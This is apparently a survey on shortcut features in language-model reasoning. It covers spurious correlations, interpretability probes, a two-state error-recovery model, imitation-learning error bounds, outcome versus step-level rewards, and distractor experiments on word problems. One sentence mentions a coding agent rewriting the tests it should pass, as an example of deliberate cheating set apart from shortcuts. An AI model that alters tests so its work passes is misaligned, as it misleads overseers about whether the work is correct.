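# Shortcut Features in Early Reasoning Steps and the Errors That Follow

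## Shortcut features and multi-step prediction

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to solve a task by a rule that works on familiar cases and fails on others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many examples. An image classifier that has seen cows mostly on pasture fails on a cow at the beach, because it relies on grass to predict "cow". Much of the early work concerned models that answer in a single step. Many current models work in several steps, each of which takes the earlier ones as input, so a shortcut in an early step can cause errors in later ones even if nothing else goes wrong. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, how often models recover, and whether early steps matter more than late ones.

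### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A feature, in the ordinary sense, is a property of the input, such as the colour of a wing, water in the background of a photograph, or the word "more" in a sentence. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as one between a task's target and any input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey's running example is a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear near water, so the background predicts the label quite well, but a model that relies on it can misclassify a landbird in front of a lake.

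Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the model is meant to do. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's shape would be spurious. A spurious correlation may reflect a real fact about the world, such as waterbirds tending to be near water, or an accident of data collection, such as a photographer's signature appearing only on the waterbird pictures.

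Ordinary testing rarely exposes a shortcut, and a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. Nothing in the training data indicated that the answer should depend on shape rather than position. Training rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, and the shortcut is often easier to learn or less noisy.

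Some shortcuts use relevant features, but too few of them. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) studies models that add long numbers. Each digit of the sum depends on the two digits in its column and on the carry from the right. A rule that uses only a few columns to the right usually finds the carry. With random digits, a window of w columns does not determine the carry with probability 10^-w, or one time in a thousand for three columns. The rule still fails on long chains of carries, even though the digits in the window are not spurious features.

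The working definition of a shortcut therefore has to be slightly wider than the survey's. Here, a shortcut is a rule that relies on spurious or incomplete features, works on usual cases, and fails when the cue no longer predicts the correct answer. Deliberate cheating, such as a coding agent rewriting the tests it should pass, is a different problem.

### An invented example

The following problem is invented. Ann has 12 pens, 5 more than Bob. How many pens do they have together? Bob has 7, so the answer is 19. Now suppose that a model works in steps and that the word "more" triggers addition:

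1. Bob has 12 + 5 = 17 pens.
2. Together they have 12 + 17 = 29 pens.
3. The answer is 29.

The model chose the wrong operation in the first step, though it did the arithmetic correctly. The other two steps are valid given the first, so a checker that looked only at them would find no error. A later step could still catch the mistake by comparing the two numbers, because Ann should have more pens than Bob and 12 is less than 17.

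Keywords are a well-known cue in math word problems. *Word problems* (Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues, 2015), a review of research on how people solve them, reports that textbooks supply keywords that correlate highly with the right operation, and that eye-tracking studies show readers fixating on those words and translating them directly into arithmetic. In a brain-imaging study, *Operation-Specific Lexical Consistency Effect in Fronto-Insular-Parietal Network During Word Problem Solving*, participants got 5.6% of problems wrong when the keyword pointed to the wrong operation and 2.2% when it pointed to the right one.

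Language models have shown the same weakness, often more strongly. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024) tested models on 500 generated pairs of problems that differed in one sentence, whose keyword suggested either the right operation or the wrong one. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo solved 90.4% of the problems when the keyword suggested the right operation and 72.4% when it suggested the wrong one. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 solved 67.0% and 28.6%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo showed almost no difference. Step-by-step reasoning usually raised accuracy and widened the gap, although accuracy without it was so low that there was little room for a gap.

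Only the wording differed within a pair, so the wording must have caused the difference in results. The comparison does not show at which step the wording took effect, or whether the model ever came close to correcting itself. The models are also old. By mid-2025, *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) rated language models as excellent solvers of such exercises, while arguing that they solve them without making sense of the problems. A current model would very likely get Ann's pens right, but the example is still useful because the same kind of failure can recur in problems that are hard for current models.

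### What it means for a feature to be active

"Feature" has a second meaning inside a network. At each layer a model holds its input as a long list of numbers, called activations or the hidden state. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute, often assume that this list is a sum of simpler parts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the usual form:

h = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + b

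Here h is the hidden state, each f is a direction that stands for one concept, each α is the strength of that concept in the current input, and b is a constant. A feature is active, or fires, when its strength is clearly above zero. In the pens problem, an active shortcut feature might be a direction whose strength rises at the word "more" and which makes the model more likely to write a plus sign. Both parts of this description need checking, because a direction can track the word without affecting the sum.

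The readings are also noisy. Models appear to represent more features than the hidden state has dimensions (superposition), so the features' directions overlap and a reading of one feature is partly affected by others.

One of the two main tools in this work is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a half-finished run will end in the right answer. A successful probe shows that the activations contain that information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats probes as useful clues that do not explain a mechanism without a causal test.

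Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A probe for future errors with an AUROC of 0.8 scores a random failing run above a random successful one 80% of the time. AUROC does not measure how common failing runs are.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active features, drawn from a much larger dictionary, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), it remains unsettled whether these features match the directions the model uses.

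Some researchers now doubt that interpreting a model requires an extra network such as a sparse autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that individual neurons describe a model's computation about as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons for each token (a word or word fragment) as the smallest. Whether a shortcut feature appears to fire therefore depends partly on the tool used to measure it.

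Early firing can mean that a shortcut feature is measured as active during the first steps, or that a shortcut visibly guides the choice made there, as when the model writes "12 + 5". The second is easier to verify but misses cases where the shortcut doesn't appear in the written reasoning. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), cites experiments in which reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changed a model's answer, while its written reasoning justified the answer on other, plausible-sounding grounds.

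### How one step feeds the next

A run is one attempt at a problem, from the first step to the answer. What counts as a step depends on the kind of model.

In written chain-of-thought, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, predicting each token from the problem and everything written so far. A step is a sentence or segment of this text. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as transforming the network's current state, using the stored context, and then decoding the result into a token. A later sentence can retract "Bob has 17 pens", but the words remain in the context. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads, the components that retrieve information from earlier text, which carry interim results forward between steps. Presumably they would carry an incorrect 17 forward as readily as a correct 7.

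A masked diffusion model begins with every position of its answer hidden. It repeatedly predicts all the hidden positions and reveals one or more of them, in any order. A widely used rule, confidence decoding, reveals the position where the model assigns the highest probability to its top choice. Here a step is a revealed token, and the first one may be at the end of the answer, so the model could reveal Ann and Bob's total before Bob's number. Whether diffusion can keep refining a whole answer at once, as Zhu and colleagues present it, depends on the decoder. In the standard decoding that Kim and No examined, a revealed token stays fixed unless an extra procedure hides it again.

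In latent reasoning, the network transforms its hidden state at each step and passes the result directly to the next step without decoding it into words. Coconut, an early method of this type, uses the hidden state from one step as the input to the next, which *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) writes as z_t = h_(t−1). Looped transformers, which *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes, repeatedly apply the same block of layers to the hidden state, and each pass is one step.

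Zhu and colleagues estimate that a written token carries about 15 bits and a hidden state with 2,560 numbers carries about 40,960. In principle, such a state could keep both 7 and 17 as candidates until a later pass selects one. However, it also leaves no written sentence in which a human reader could catch a mistake.

### Three meanings of "early"

In the literature, "early" can mean the first steps of a run, the first layers of a network, or the first part of training. The thesis about early shortcuts concerns the first steps of a run, and results about layers or training do not transfer to it.

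A model passes its input through all of its layers to produce each token, so a shortcut can be active in the early layers even while the model writes its last step. Pan and colleagues report work on questions that need two facts in sequence, such as the birthplace of a film's director. The early layers identify the linking person, in this case the director, and later layers use that result, all before the model writes a word. "Early in training" refers to the period when the network is still learning. In small models trained from scratch on symbolic tasks, a mechanism that memorises answers forms first and gradually gives way to one that generalises. Whatever order its mechanisms formed in, a finished network can still use a shortcut at any point in a run.

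Looped transformers blur the distinction between early layers and early steps, since each pass through the block is both extra depth and another step. Counting passes keeps the meaning of "early" fixed. A smaller ambiguity is that some researchers count steps from the start of the run, while others count how many remain before the answer. The two orderings agree when all problems are the same length, but they can differ when a study mixes three-step and ten-step problems.

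### Three claims and the error gap

The idea that early shortcuts lead to wrong answers contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The first is that models use shortcuts more often in early steps than in later ones. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, tested this with artificial arithmetic problems much like the one about pens. For each step, they added a tempting but irrelevant statement, gave the model the correct steps up to that point, and recorded whether it chose the useful statement or the distractor. Models chose the distractor more often when more steps remained, and the effect was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Because the earlier steps were always correct, the experiment isolates the choice at each step and doesn't show what happens after a bad one.

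The second claim, lock-in, is that later steps fail to undo the early mistake. Testing it requires following a run past the wrong step. Pan and colleagues cite cases in which a model made an early mistake and still reached the right answer, sometimes without correcting the text it had written. Lock-in is therefore a claim about how often later steps fail to recover, which a formal model of recovery can express as a probability.

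Early shortcuts might be frequent but mostly harmless because models repair them. They might also be no more frequent than late ones but do more damage by starting a cascade, a chain of later errors that each depend on an earlier one. More steps follow an early mistake than a late one, which gives the model more chances both to build on the mistake and to recover from it. Which effect is larger does not follow from the definitions alone.

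The third claim is that runs with early firing end in error more often than runs without it. The measure is the error gap:

error gap = P(wrong answer | early firing) − P(wrong answer | no early firing)

As a hypothetical example, if 40 of 100 runs end in a wrong answer when the shortcut feature fires early, and 15 of 100 do when it doesn't, the error rates differ by 25 percentage points.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test problems, because a shortcut often gives the right answer. A model can therefore rely heavily on a shortcut and still show only a small gap on a standard benchmark. One of Kim and No's addition models, trained to follow its own confidence, produced 751 digits before filling in any of the carry chain below them. For all 751, it followed a cruder shortcut than the window of columns described earlier. It assumed that the carry into a column equalled the carry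 that the column's own two digits would produce. The model got 441 digits right, where the assumed carry was correct, and 310 wrong, where it was not. That is an error rate of 41% on problems chosen for their long carry chains. The same rule would have made no errors on a test set containing only cases where the assumed carry was correct. Collections of word problems tend to contain mostly cases where a shortcut works. In three public collections, the researchers who ran the keyword experiment found 15 comparison problems whose keyword fitted the operation and 3 whose keyword did not, so a model that always followed the keyword would choose the wrong operation in only one in six.

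A large gap does not show that early firing caused the errors. A hard problem or general uncertainty in the model may produce both the firing and the failure. Overlap between features can make the wrong one appear active. Annotators can also create a gap where none exists if they decide that an early step "used a shortcut" after seeing the wrong answer. Showing cause requires changing the firing while keeping the problem the same. In the problem about Ann's pens, that would mean suppressing the suspected feature in the first step, letting the model continue, and counting how often it still arrives at 29.

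## Theory of how early errors persist

How often an early mistake survives to the final answer depends on how often correct runs go wrong and how often wrong runs recover. A model with only these two rates is enough to derive several consequences, some unexpected.

### A two-state model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. After each step, a run is either correct or wrong. At the next step, a correct run goes wrong with probability e, and a wrong run recovers with probability r. Both probabilities stay the same throughout the run, regardless of its earlier states. A run that is wrong after the last step gives a wrong answer.

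Let p_t be the probability that the run is wrong after step t. Either it was already wrong and did not recover, or it was correct and has just gone wrong:

p_t = (1 − r)p_(t−1) + e(1 − p_(t−1)) = e + (1 − r − e)p_(t−1)

Now compare a run that is wrong after step s with one that is correct after step s. Both follow the same equation, so the constant e cancels when we subtract one from the other. The difference between their probabilities of being wrong starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 1 − r − e at each step. After the last step, T, it is

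gap = (1 − r − e)^(T − s)

With 10 steps, e = 0.02 and r = 0.05, a run that starts wrong ends wrong 66% of the time, compared with 14% for a run that starts correct. The gap is 0.93^9, or about 0.52. If r = 0.30, the percentages are 9% and 6%, and the gap is 0.68^9, or about 0.03.

Lock-in therefore depends mostly on recovery. Although r and e enter the formula in the same way, a model that is good at a task rarely goes wrong at a given step, so e can vary only a little, while r could be almost anything from 0 to 1. Halving e to 0.01 raises the larger gap only from 0.52 to 0.57. The gap grows because fewer of the comparison runs go wrong later. The probability that a wrong run never recovers is (1 − r)^9, which does not depend on e. It is 63% when r = 0.05 and 4% when r = 0.30.

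The error gap defined earlier compares runs with and without early firing, but a shortcut that fires doesn't always produce a wrong step. If firing raises the chance of a wrong first step from 2% to 40%, the error gap is 0.38 × 0.52, or about 20 percentage points, when recovery is low and about 1 point when it is high. A shortcut that fires equally often in two models can therefore be a serious problem in one and have little visible effect in the other.

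*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same equation to a different process, in which models answer a question and then try to correct the whole answer over several rounds. Here, 1 − e is the probability of keeping a right answer, and r is the probability of fixing a wrong one. Yang and colleagues estimated both from a single round, and the resulting curve closely matched accuracy over five rounds. With Llama 3 8B, they also set the starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and it converged to the same final accuracy each time, as the equation predicts. However, the model saw only its latest answer in each round, whereas a model writing a chain of thought sees everything it has written so far. The paper leaves long chains of thought to future work.

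An average recovery rate can also be misleading. Suppose r is 0.60 on half of the problems and zero on the other half. The average is still 0.30, but the gap is now the average of 0.38^9 and 0.98^9, which is about 0.42 instead of 0.03. Almost all of it comes from the problems where the model never recovers. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some recovery from inserted errors in every model it tested, so r is above zero on average, but lock-in could still be strong on particular problems.

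### Early errors compared with late ones

In the two-state model, a late error does more harm than an early one. The table gives the gap at the end of a 10-step run, again with e = 0.02.

| Step at which the run is wrong | Gap if r = 0.05 | Gap if r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this model, an early error is less likely than a late one to persist to the end of the run, contrary to what the word "cascade" suggests. Errors do not grow, and the run can recover at any step after an error, so only an error at the last step has no chance of being corrected.

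Early steps can still account for more of the wrong answers if they fail much more often. Suppose the first step goes wrong 10% of the time and each later step 2% of the time. When r = 0.05, the first step contributes 0.10 × 0.52, or 5.2 percentage points, to the final error rate, and the last step contributes 2 points. When r = 0.30, the first step contributes only 0.3 points. So even if models rely on shortcuts more in early steps, as the distractor experiment by Aoki and colleagues suggests, the effect on final answers may be small.

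A single early error does more harm than a single late one only under an extra assumption. One possible assumption is that many later steps reuse the early result. Suppose Bob's wrong number of pens, 17, feeds into five later calculations, and the answer depends on all five. In each calculation, the model independently detects the wrong number with probability 0.8. The chance that at least one calculation goes wrong is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If only one late calculation uses a wrong number, the chance is 20%.

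That result assumes the model must catch the error separately each time. If it corrected Bob's number everywhere after noticing the error once, reuse would help, because the model would have five chances to notice and would miss the error every time with probability 0.2^5, or about 0.0003. Frequent reuse makes an error more harmful, but it also makes the model more likely to catch it.

Another possibility is that recovery becomes less likely as the run proceeds, perhaps because the model commits to a line of reasoning. Suppose r is 0.30 up to step 5 and 0.02 afterwards. The gap after a first-step error is then 0.68^4 × 0.96^5, or about 0.17, more than five times what it was with steady recovery. An error at step 5 gives a larger gap of 0.96^5, or about 0.82. Falling recovery makes early errors last longer, but on its own it can't make them worse than late ones, because an early error has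 all the same chances of repair as a late error, plus some earlier ones.

Early errors survive more often than late ones only if they are harder to repair. A model might, for example, treat its first steps as given and check only the recent ones. Suppose r, the chance of repair at each later step, is 0.05 for an error made at step 1 and 0.30 for an error made at step 8. Leaving aside new errors, the early one survives to the end with probability 0.95^9, or 63%, and the late one with probability 0.70^2, or 49%. Even then, an error at step 9 would survive 70% of the time if its r were also 0.30. Experiments that insert a wrong step at different points can test whether early errors are harder for real models to repair.

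### Compounding error in imitation learning

The worry that early errors lead to more errors is older than language models. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert, for example to steer a car in a racing game. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the usual way of training such programs leads to compounding errors. The program trains only on situations that the expert encountered. After a mistake, it may reach a situation the expert never encountered, where it has not learned what to do, and make more mistakes.

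Their bound concerns the total cost of a run of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the learner departs from the expert's choice at rate ε in situations the expert encounters, its expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Roughly, the learner has at most a Tε chance of leaving the expert's path, and after leaving it may incur the maximum cost at each of up to T steps. With ε = 0.02, the bound is 2 for 10 steps and 8 for 20 steps.

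The bound is a worst case because it assumes nothing about the learner's behaviour off the expert's path, so it must allow for a learner that never recovers. It also sums the loss over every step, so an early error can add more to the total than a late one. In the two-state model with r = 0.05, an error at step 1 adds about 7.4 wrong steps to a 10-step run, counting itself, while an error at step 10 adds one. If only the final answer is scored, the loss for a run is at most 1, and the same reasoning gives a bound of Tε. Much of the apparent conflict between "early errors compound" and "late errors matter more" comes from whether one counts all wrong steps or only wrong final answers.

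Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that quadratic growth really can occur. They cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

The two-state model gives exactly this formula when the recovery rate r equals the error rate e. With both rates at 0.02, the expected number of wrong steps is about 1 in a 10-step run and 38 in a 100-step run. Raising r to 0.30 lowers these numbers to about 0.5 and 6. In a long run, the share of wrong steps settles at e/(e + r), here 6.25%, so the total grows in proportion to the run's length rather than its square.

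Ross and colleagues prove a linear bound of this kind. Suppose ε now measures mistakes in the situations the learner itself reaches, and a single wrong action adds at most u to the cost the expert would incur from then on. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is a small constant if the expert could recover within a few steps. Their training method, DAgger, aims for a low ε by letting the learner act, asking the expert what it would have done in the situations that came up, and adding those examples to the training data. A language model that has learned to continue from its own mistakes is in a similar position, so the quadratic bound need not describe it.

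A simpler version of this worry is well known from the debate about language models. If each token is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a text of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens. This is the r = 0 case of the two-state model, where one error is final. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to Yann LeCun and rejects it.

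Arbuzov and colleagues object mainly that most tokens can't do much damage. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. If only nine tokens in a 100-token text could derail it, and each did so 1% of the time, the text would stay on track with probability 0.99^9, or about 91%. This figure is optimistic, because the error rate for such key tokens is presumably higher than the average. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their account as a synthesis, and nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one benchmark. The account is also compatible with lock-in, because they expect the text after a wrong key token to stay fluent and consistent with the mistake.

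Errors can also do more damage when they depend on one another. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on long, repetitive tasks dropped sharply, typically at lengths of about 10 to 300, far below the models' context limits. Independent errors would have produced a steady exponential decline. The proposed explanation is that an error at one position makes errors at others more likely. A model based on this explanation fits the pattern, but the study does not derive that model from how attention works.

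### Disturbances in the problem itself

A misleading word in a problem differs from a mistaken first step in one important way: it stays there for the model to read again. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, a paper accepted at the ICLR 2026 conference, analyse how a change in the input affects a chain of thought. They treat reasoning as a repeated calculation, h_k = f(h_(k−1), x), in which each hidden state depends on the previous one and on the problem x. They then assume that f cannot react too violently to small changes:

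‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖

Here γ limits how much of a difference in the hidden state carries over to the next step, and C limits how much a difference in the problem adds at each step. If the problem changes by an amount δ, the hidden state after K steps changes by at most

(Aγ^K + (C/(1 − γ))(1 − γ^K))‖δ‖

where A is the largest ratio between the change in the first hidden state and the change in the problem. When γ is below 1, the first term fades, much as an early error fades in the two-state model. The second term approaches C/(1 − γ), because the altered problem enters the calculation again at every step. Wang and colleagues conclude that even an infinitely long chain of thought can't be guaranteed to remove the effect of a changed input, and this does follow from their assumptions as a statement about the bound.

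They also conclude that longer reasoning reduces the effect, which does not follow. The bound falls with more steps only if A is larger than C/(1 − γ). But the first hidden state is f(0, x), so by their assumption A is at most C. That is smaller than C/(1 − γ), so the bound rises with the number of steps. With γ = 0.5 and C = 1, applying the assumption step by step gives bounds of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 times the change in the input after one, two and three steps, and the bound approaches 2 as steps are added.

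The experimental evidence that longer reasoning helps is separate from the theorem. Wang and colleagues gave four models the same questions under different prompts and measured how much the answers varied. When they asked for between 1 and 16 steps, variation fell at first and then levelled off. Their estimates of γ ranged from 0.014 to 0.896, below 1 for every model and dataset, although the fit treated the upper bound as an exact equation. More importantly for shortcuts, they measured consistency rather than correctness. A model that relies on the same misleading keyword under every prompt gives the same wrong answer each time, so its variation score is zero.

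The distinction between passing and lasting disturbances also applies to the two-state model. If a misleading cue raises e from 0.02 to 0.10 at every step, with r = 0.30, the chance of a wrong answer after 10 steps is about 25%, compared with 6% without the cue. This gap of 19 percentage points arises even though the model recovers quickly and a single error at step 1 would hardly matter. A drop in accuracy from a planted cue is therefore not, by itself, evidence of lock-in.

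### Why rewarding final answers might favour shortcuts

So far, e and r have been treated as given, but they depend on how the model reasons, which training shapes. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning favours shortcuts when it rewards a model only for a correct final answer.

In their causal model, three hidden factors produce each problem. C is the logical structure that determines the answer (a different C from the constant above), S is a set of surface patterns that go with the answer in the training data, and the rest is noise. In the pens problem, C is the comparison between Ann and Bob, and S includes the word "more". R is the reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The central assumption, which they call Markovian screening, is that S makes C redundant on the training data:

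R ⊥ C | S

The first assumption is that once we know the surface patterns S, the logical structure C adds no information about the reward. This would hold if "more" meant addition in every training problem. The second is that S takes far fewer examples to learn than C. A model can then earn nearly the full reward with an internal representation built from S alone, and training will tend to find that representation first. Chen and colleagues describe this preference as a trade-off between predicting the reward and compressing the input, though they note that the trade-off is a way of thinking about training, not the loss developers use.

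The result depends mostly on the two assumptions. A representation built only from S contains no extra information about C by construction, so the theorem mainly shows that such a solution exists. The conclusion that training selects this solution comes from the assumption about ease of learning. Screening is also a strong condition. If the keyword pointed to the wrong operation in even one training problem out of twenty, a model that read the comparison correctly would earn more reward than one that followed the keyword, so training would put some pressure on the model to learn C.

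The coverage bound concerns what happens on new kinds of problems. Chen and colleagues group together all problems that need the same reasoning, and let η be the share of these groups, suitably weighted, in which the shortcut still works. If δ is the smallest average loss in the remaining groups, then

error on new problems ≥ (1 − η)δ

With η = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, the error is at least 0.18 however many training examples there are, because adding more examples of the same kinds doesn't change η. The bound assumes that the model relies on S alone, so it describes the consequences of learning a shortcut but can't show that a given model has learned one.

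The proposed remedy is step-level rewards, which score each step of the reasoning. Chen and colleagues assume that a shortcut goes straight from the problem to the answer and can't produce valid steps in between. A model that uses it would then lose reward at the intermediate steps, and training would push it towards C. The checker that scores the steps could be imperfect, as long as it doesn't share the model's shortcuts. The assumption fits a model that guesses the answer and invents a justification, but it fits early shortcuts less well, because in the pens example only the first step is invalid.

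The experiment used 472 competition mathematics problems, each in a normal version and in a version with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. When trained with outcome rewards, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 79.2% of the normal problems and 43.6% of the altered ones. With step-level rewards, it solved 81.1% and 73.4%. Two other models also did worse on the altered problems, by 24 to 30 points under outcome rewards and about 11 points under step-level rewards. A probe trained to identify which operation a redefined symbol stood for stayed near chance on the outcome-trained models but succeeded in the deeper layers after step-level training.

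These large differences fit the theory. But the shortcut is the ordinary order of operations, which the models had learned long before the reward training, so the experiment doesn't test whether outcome rewards create shortcuts. It also doesn't isolate early steps. The outcome-trained models often restated the new rule correctly, then went back to the shortcut in later calculations.

Other theoretical work is more favorable to outcome rewards. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step-level feedback, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, if the training data cover enough of the relevant situations. The positive result in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also depends on having the right data. Both results are compatible with the argument of Chen and colleagues,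 which starts from data on which the shortcut always earns the reward. The disagreement is therefore largely about what real training data are like. Outcome rewards also have an advantage that Chen and colleagues' argument omits, because a run that goes wrong and then recovers earns the full reward. Training on outcomes can therefore raise r as well as lower e.

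## Experiments that plant a misleading cue in the problem

How often real models follow a shortcut in their first steps is an empirical question. One way to answer it is to add a misleading cue to a problem and compare a model's behaviour with and without it. Because the researcher decides which problems get the cue, problem difficulty and the model's general uncertainty can't explain the difference. Most experiments of this kind record only the final answer, but one from 2024 also recorded which statement a model chose at individual steps.

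### The apple problems

Aoki and colleagues built their test from problems like this one:

- Peggy has 5 apples.
- Walter has 2 more than Peggy.
- Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy.
- Judy has 2 more than Walter.

In one example problem, the question is how many apples Judy has. The shortest solution takes three steps: Peggy has 5, Walter has 7 and Judy has 9. The statement about Judy's mother is a distractor. It shares the name "Judy" with the question, so a model that picks statements by matching names will tend to use it.

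The distance to the answer, d, is the smallest number of steps still needed. Here d is 3 at the start, 2 once the model has written that Peggy has 5 apples, and 1 once it has Walter's number. If the model works out that Judy's mother has 2 apples, d doesn't change. That step is correct but unnecessary, and the model can still go on to work out Walter's and Judy's numbers.

In a preliminary experiment, Aoki and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are misled by such distractors. They added one irrelevant statement to each of 76 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and to artificial four-step problems like the one above. The statement was about a random person in the baseline version, while in the overlap version it was about someone connected with the person in the question, such as "James's mother".

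| Problems | Model | Used random distractor | Used overlap distractor | Correct with random distractor | Correct with overlap distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PaLM 2 | 18.4% | 57.9% | 64.5% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 43.2% | 69.7% | 30.3% | 34.2% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 35.5% | 67.1% | 81.6% | 64.5% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 21.1% | 35.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Artificial | PaLM 2 | 10.3% | 42.3% | 60.0% | 58.7% |
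| Artificial | Llama 2 | 32.6% | 67.7% | 21.3% | 14.3% |
| Artificial | GPT-3.5 | 21.0% | 15.0% | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Artificial | GPT-4 | 0% | about 0% | 98.7% | 94.0% |

Most of the models used the overlapping distractor, which shared names with the problem, more often than the random one. On GSM8K, PaLM 2 used the random distractor in 14 of the 76 problems and the overlapping one in 44. The exceptions were on the artificial problems, where GPT-3.5 used the overlapping distractor less often than the random one and GPT-4 rarely used either. Moving the distractor closer to the start of the problem had little effect, except on the artificial problems with GPT-3.5, whose use of the distractor rose from 21% to 49%.

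The models were not simply copying the worked examples in their prompts. When Aoki and colleagues rewrote the examples so that the overlapping names belonged to the solution, PaLM 2 used the distractor in 41.0% of the artificial problems, almost the same rate as before. Only Llama 2 used it clearly more often, in 82.0% of the problems.

The accuracy figures in the paper's appendix are relevant to lock-in. With overlapping names, PaLM 2 used the distractor in 30 more GSM8K problems but got only 4 more wrong. GPT-4 used it in 11 more and got 1 more wrong, but GPT-3.5 used it in 24 more and got 13 more wrong. The numbers are small, and the count of uses is rough because the researchers only checked whether the distractor's numbers appeared in the reasoning. Still, a tempting choice seems to do little harm when it leads to a detour. The mistake is more dangerous in the problem about Ann's pens,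 where the shortcut produces a false number that the next step needs.

### Early steps against late ones

The main experiment tested when in a run models fall for the distractor. It used artificial problems with five steps and a separate distractor for each of the three middle steps. After "Peggy has 5 apples", for example, the statements about Walter and about Judy's mother both mention Peggy, so both look like reasonable next steps. Aoki and colleagues wrote the correct steps up to that point into the model's answer, let it continue, and counted its choices:

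r = distractor choices / (distractor choices + correct choices)

A model that picked between the two at random would have r = 0.5. The researchers left out the first and last steps because those have special properties. The last step, for instance, is easy to find by looking for the name in the question.

The further a step was from the answer, the higher r was, and it was typically above 0.5. At those steps the models preferred the distractor to the statement they needed. Aoki and colleagues conclude that models can track only a limited number of future steps and rely on surface cues when the answer lies beyond that limit.

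GPT-4 showed the trend even though it had almost never used a distractor in the preliminary experiment. The template for the main experiment had sixteen statements instead of five, so a strong model may fall back on matching names only when it has many statements to search. A further test gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eight plain distractors for every tempting one. When they chose a distractor, it was a tempting one more often than the one time in nine expected by chance. They also chose fewer distractors as they came closer to the answer, except for GPT-3.5 with overlapping names.

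This is the most direct evidence that shortcuts guide early steps more than late ones, but every problem had five steps, so the steps furthest from the answer were also the earliest. Models may be bad at planning far ahead, as Aoki and colleagues think, or they may choose better once they have several correct steps to imitate. Testing problems of different lengths could separate these explanations, because the second step of a four-step problem and the second step of an eight-step problem come equally early but at different distances from the answer.

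The main result also comes entirely from artificial data, because the researchers couldn't build matched distractors for GSM8K. It relies only on the models' outputs, which don't show what happens inside the network. Measuring recovery requires a different design, in which researchers write a wrong step into the reasoning itself.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a replication with the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write long chains of thought and often check their own work. The closest studies test related questions but do not compare steps.

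*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that the more similar a distractor was to the question, the less accurate reasoning models were and the longer they reasoned. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the models probably reasoned for longer because they mistook similar distractors for useful information. The problem may be largely gone on easier material. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini a version of GSM8K with irrelevant facts added, and their accuracy did not fall when they reasoned for longer.

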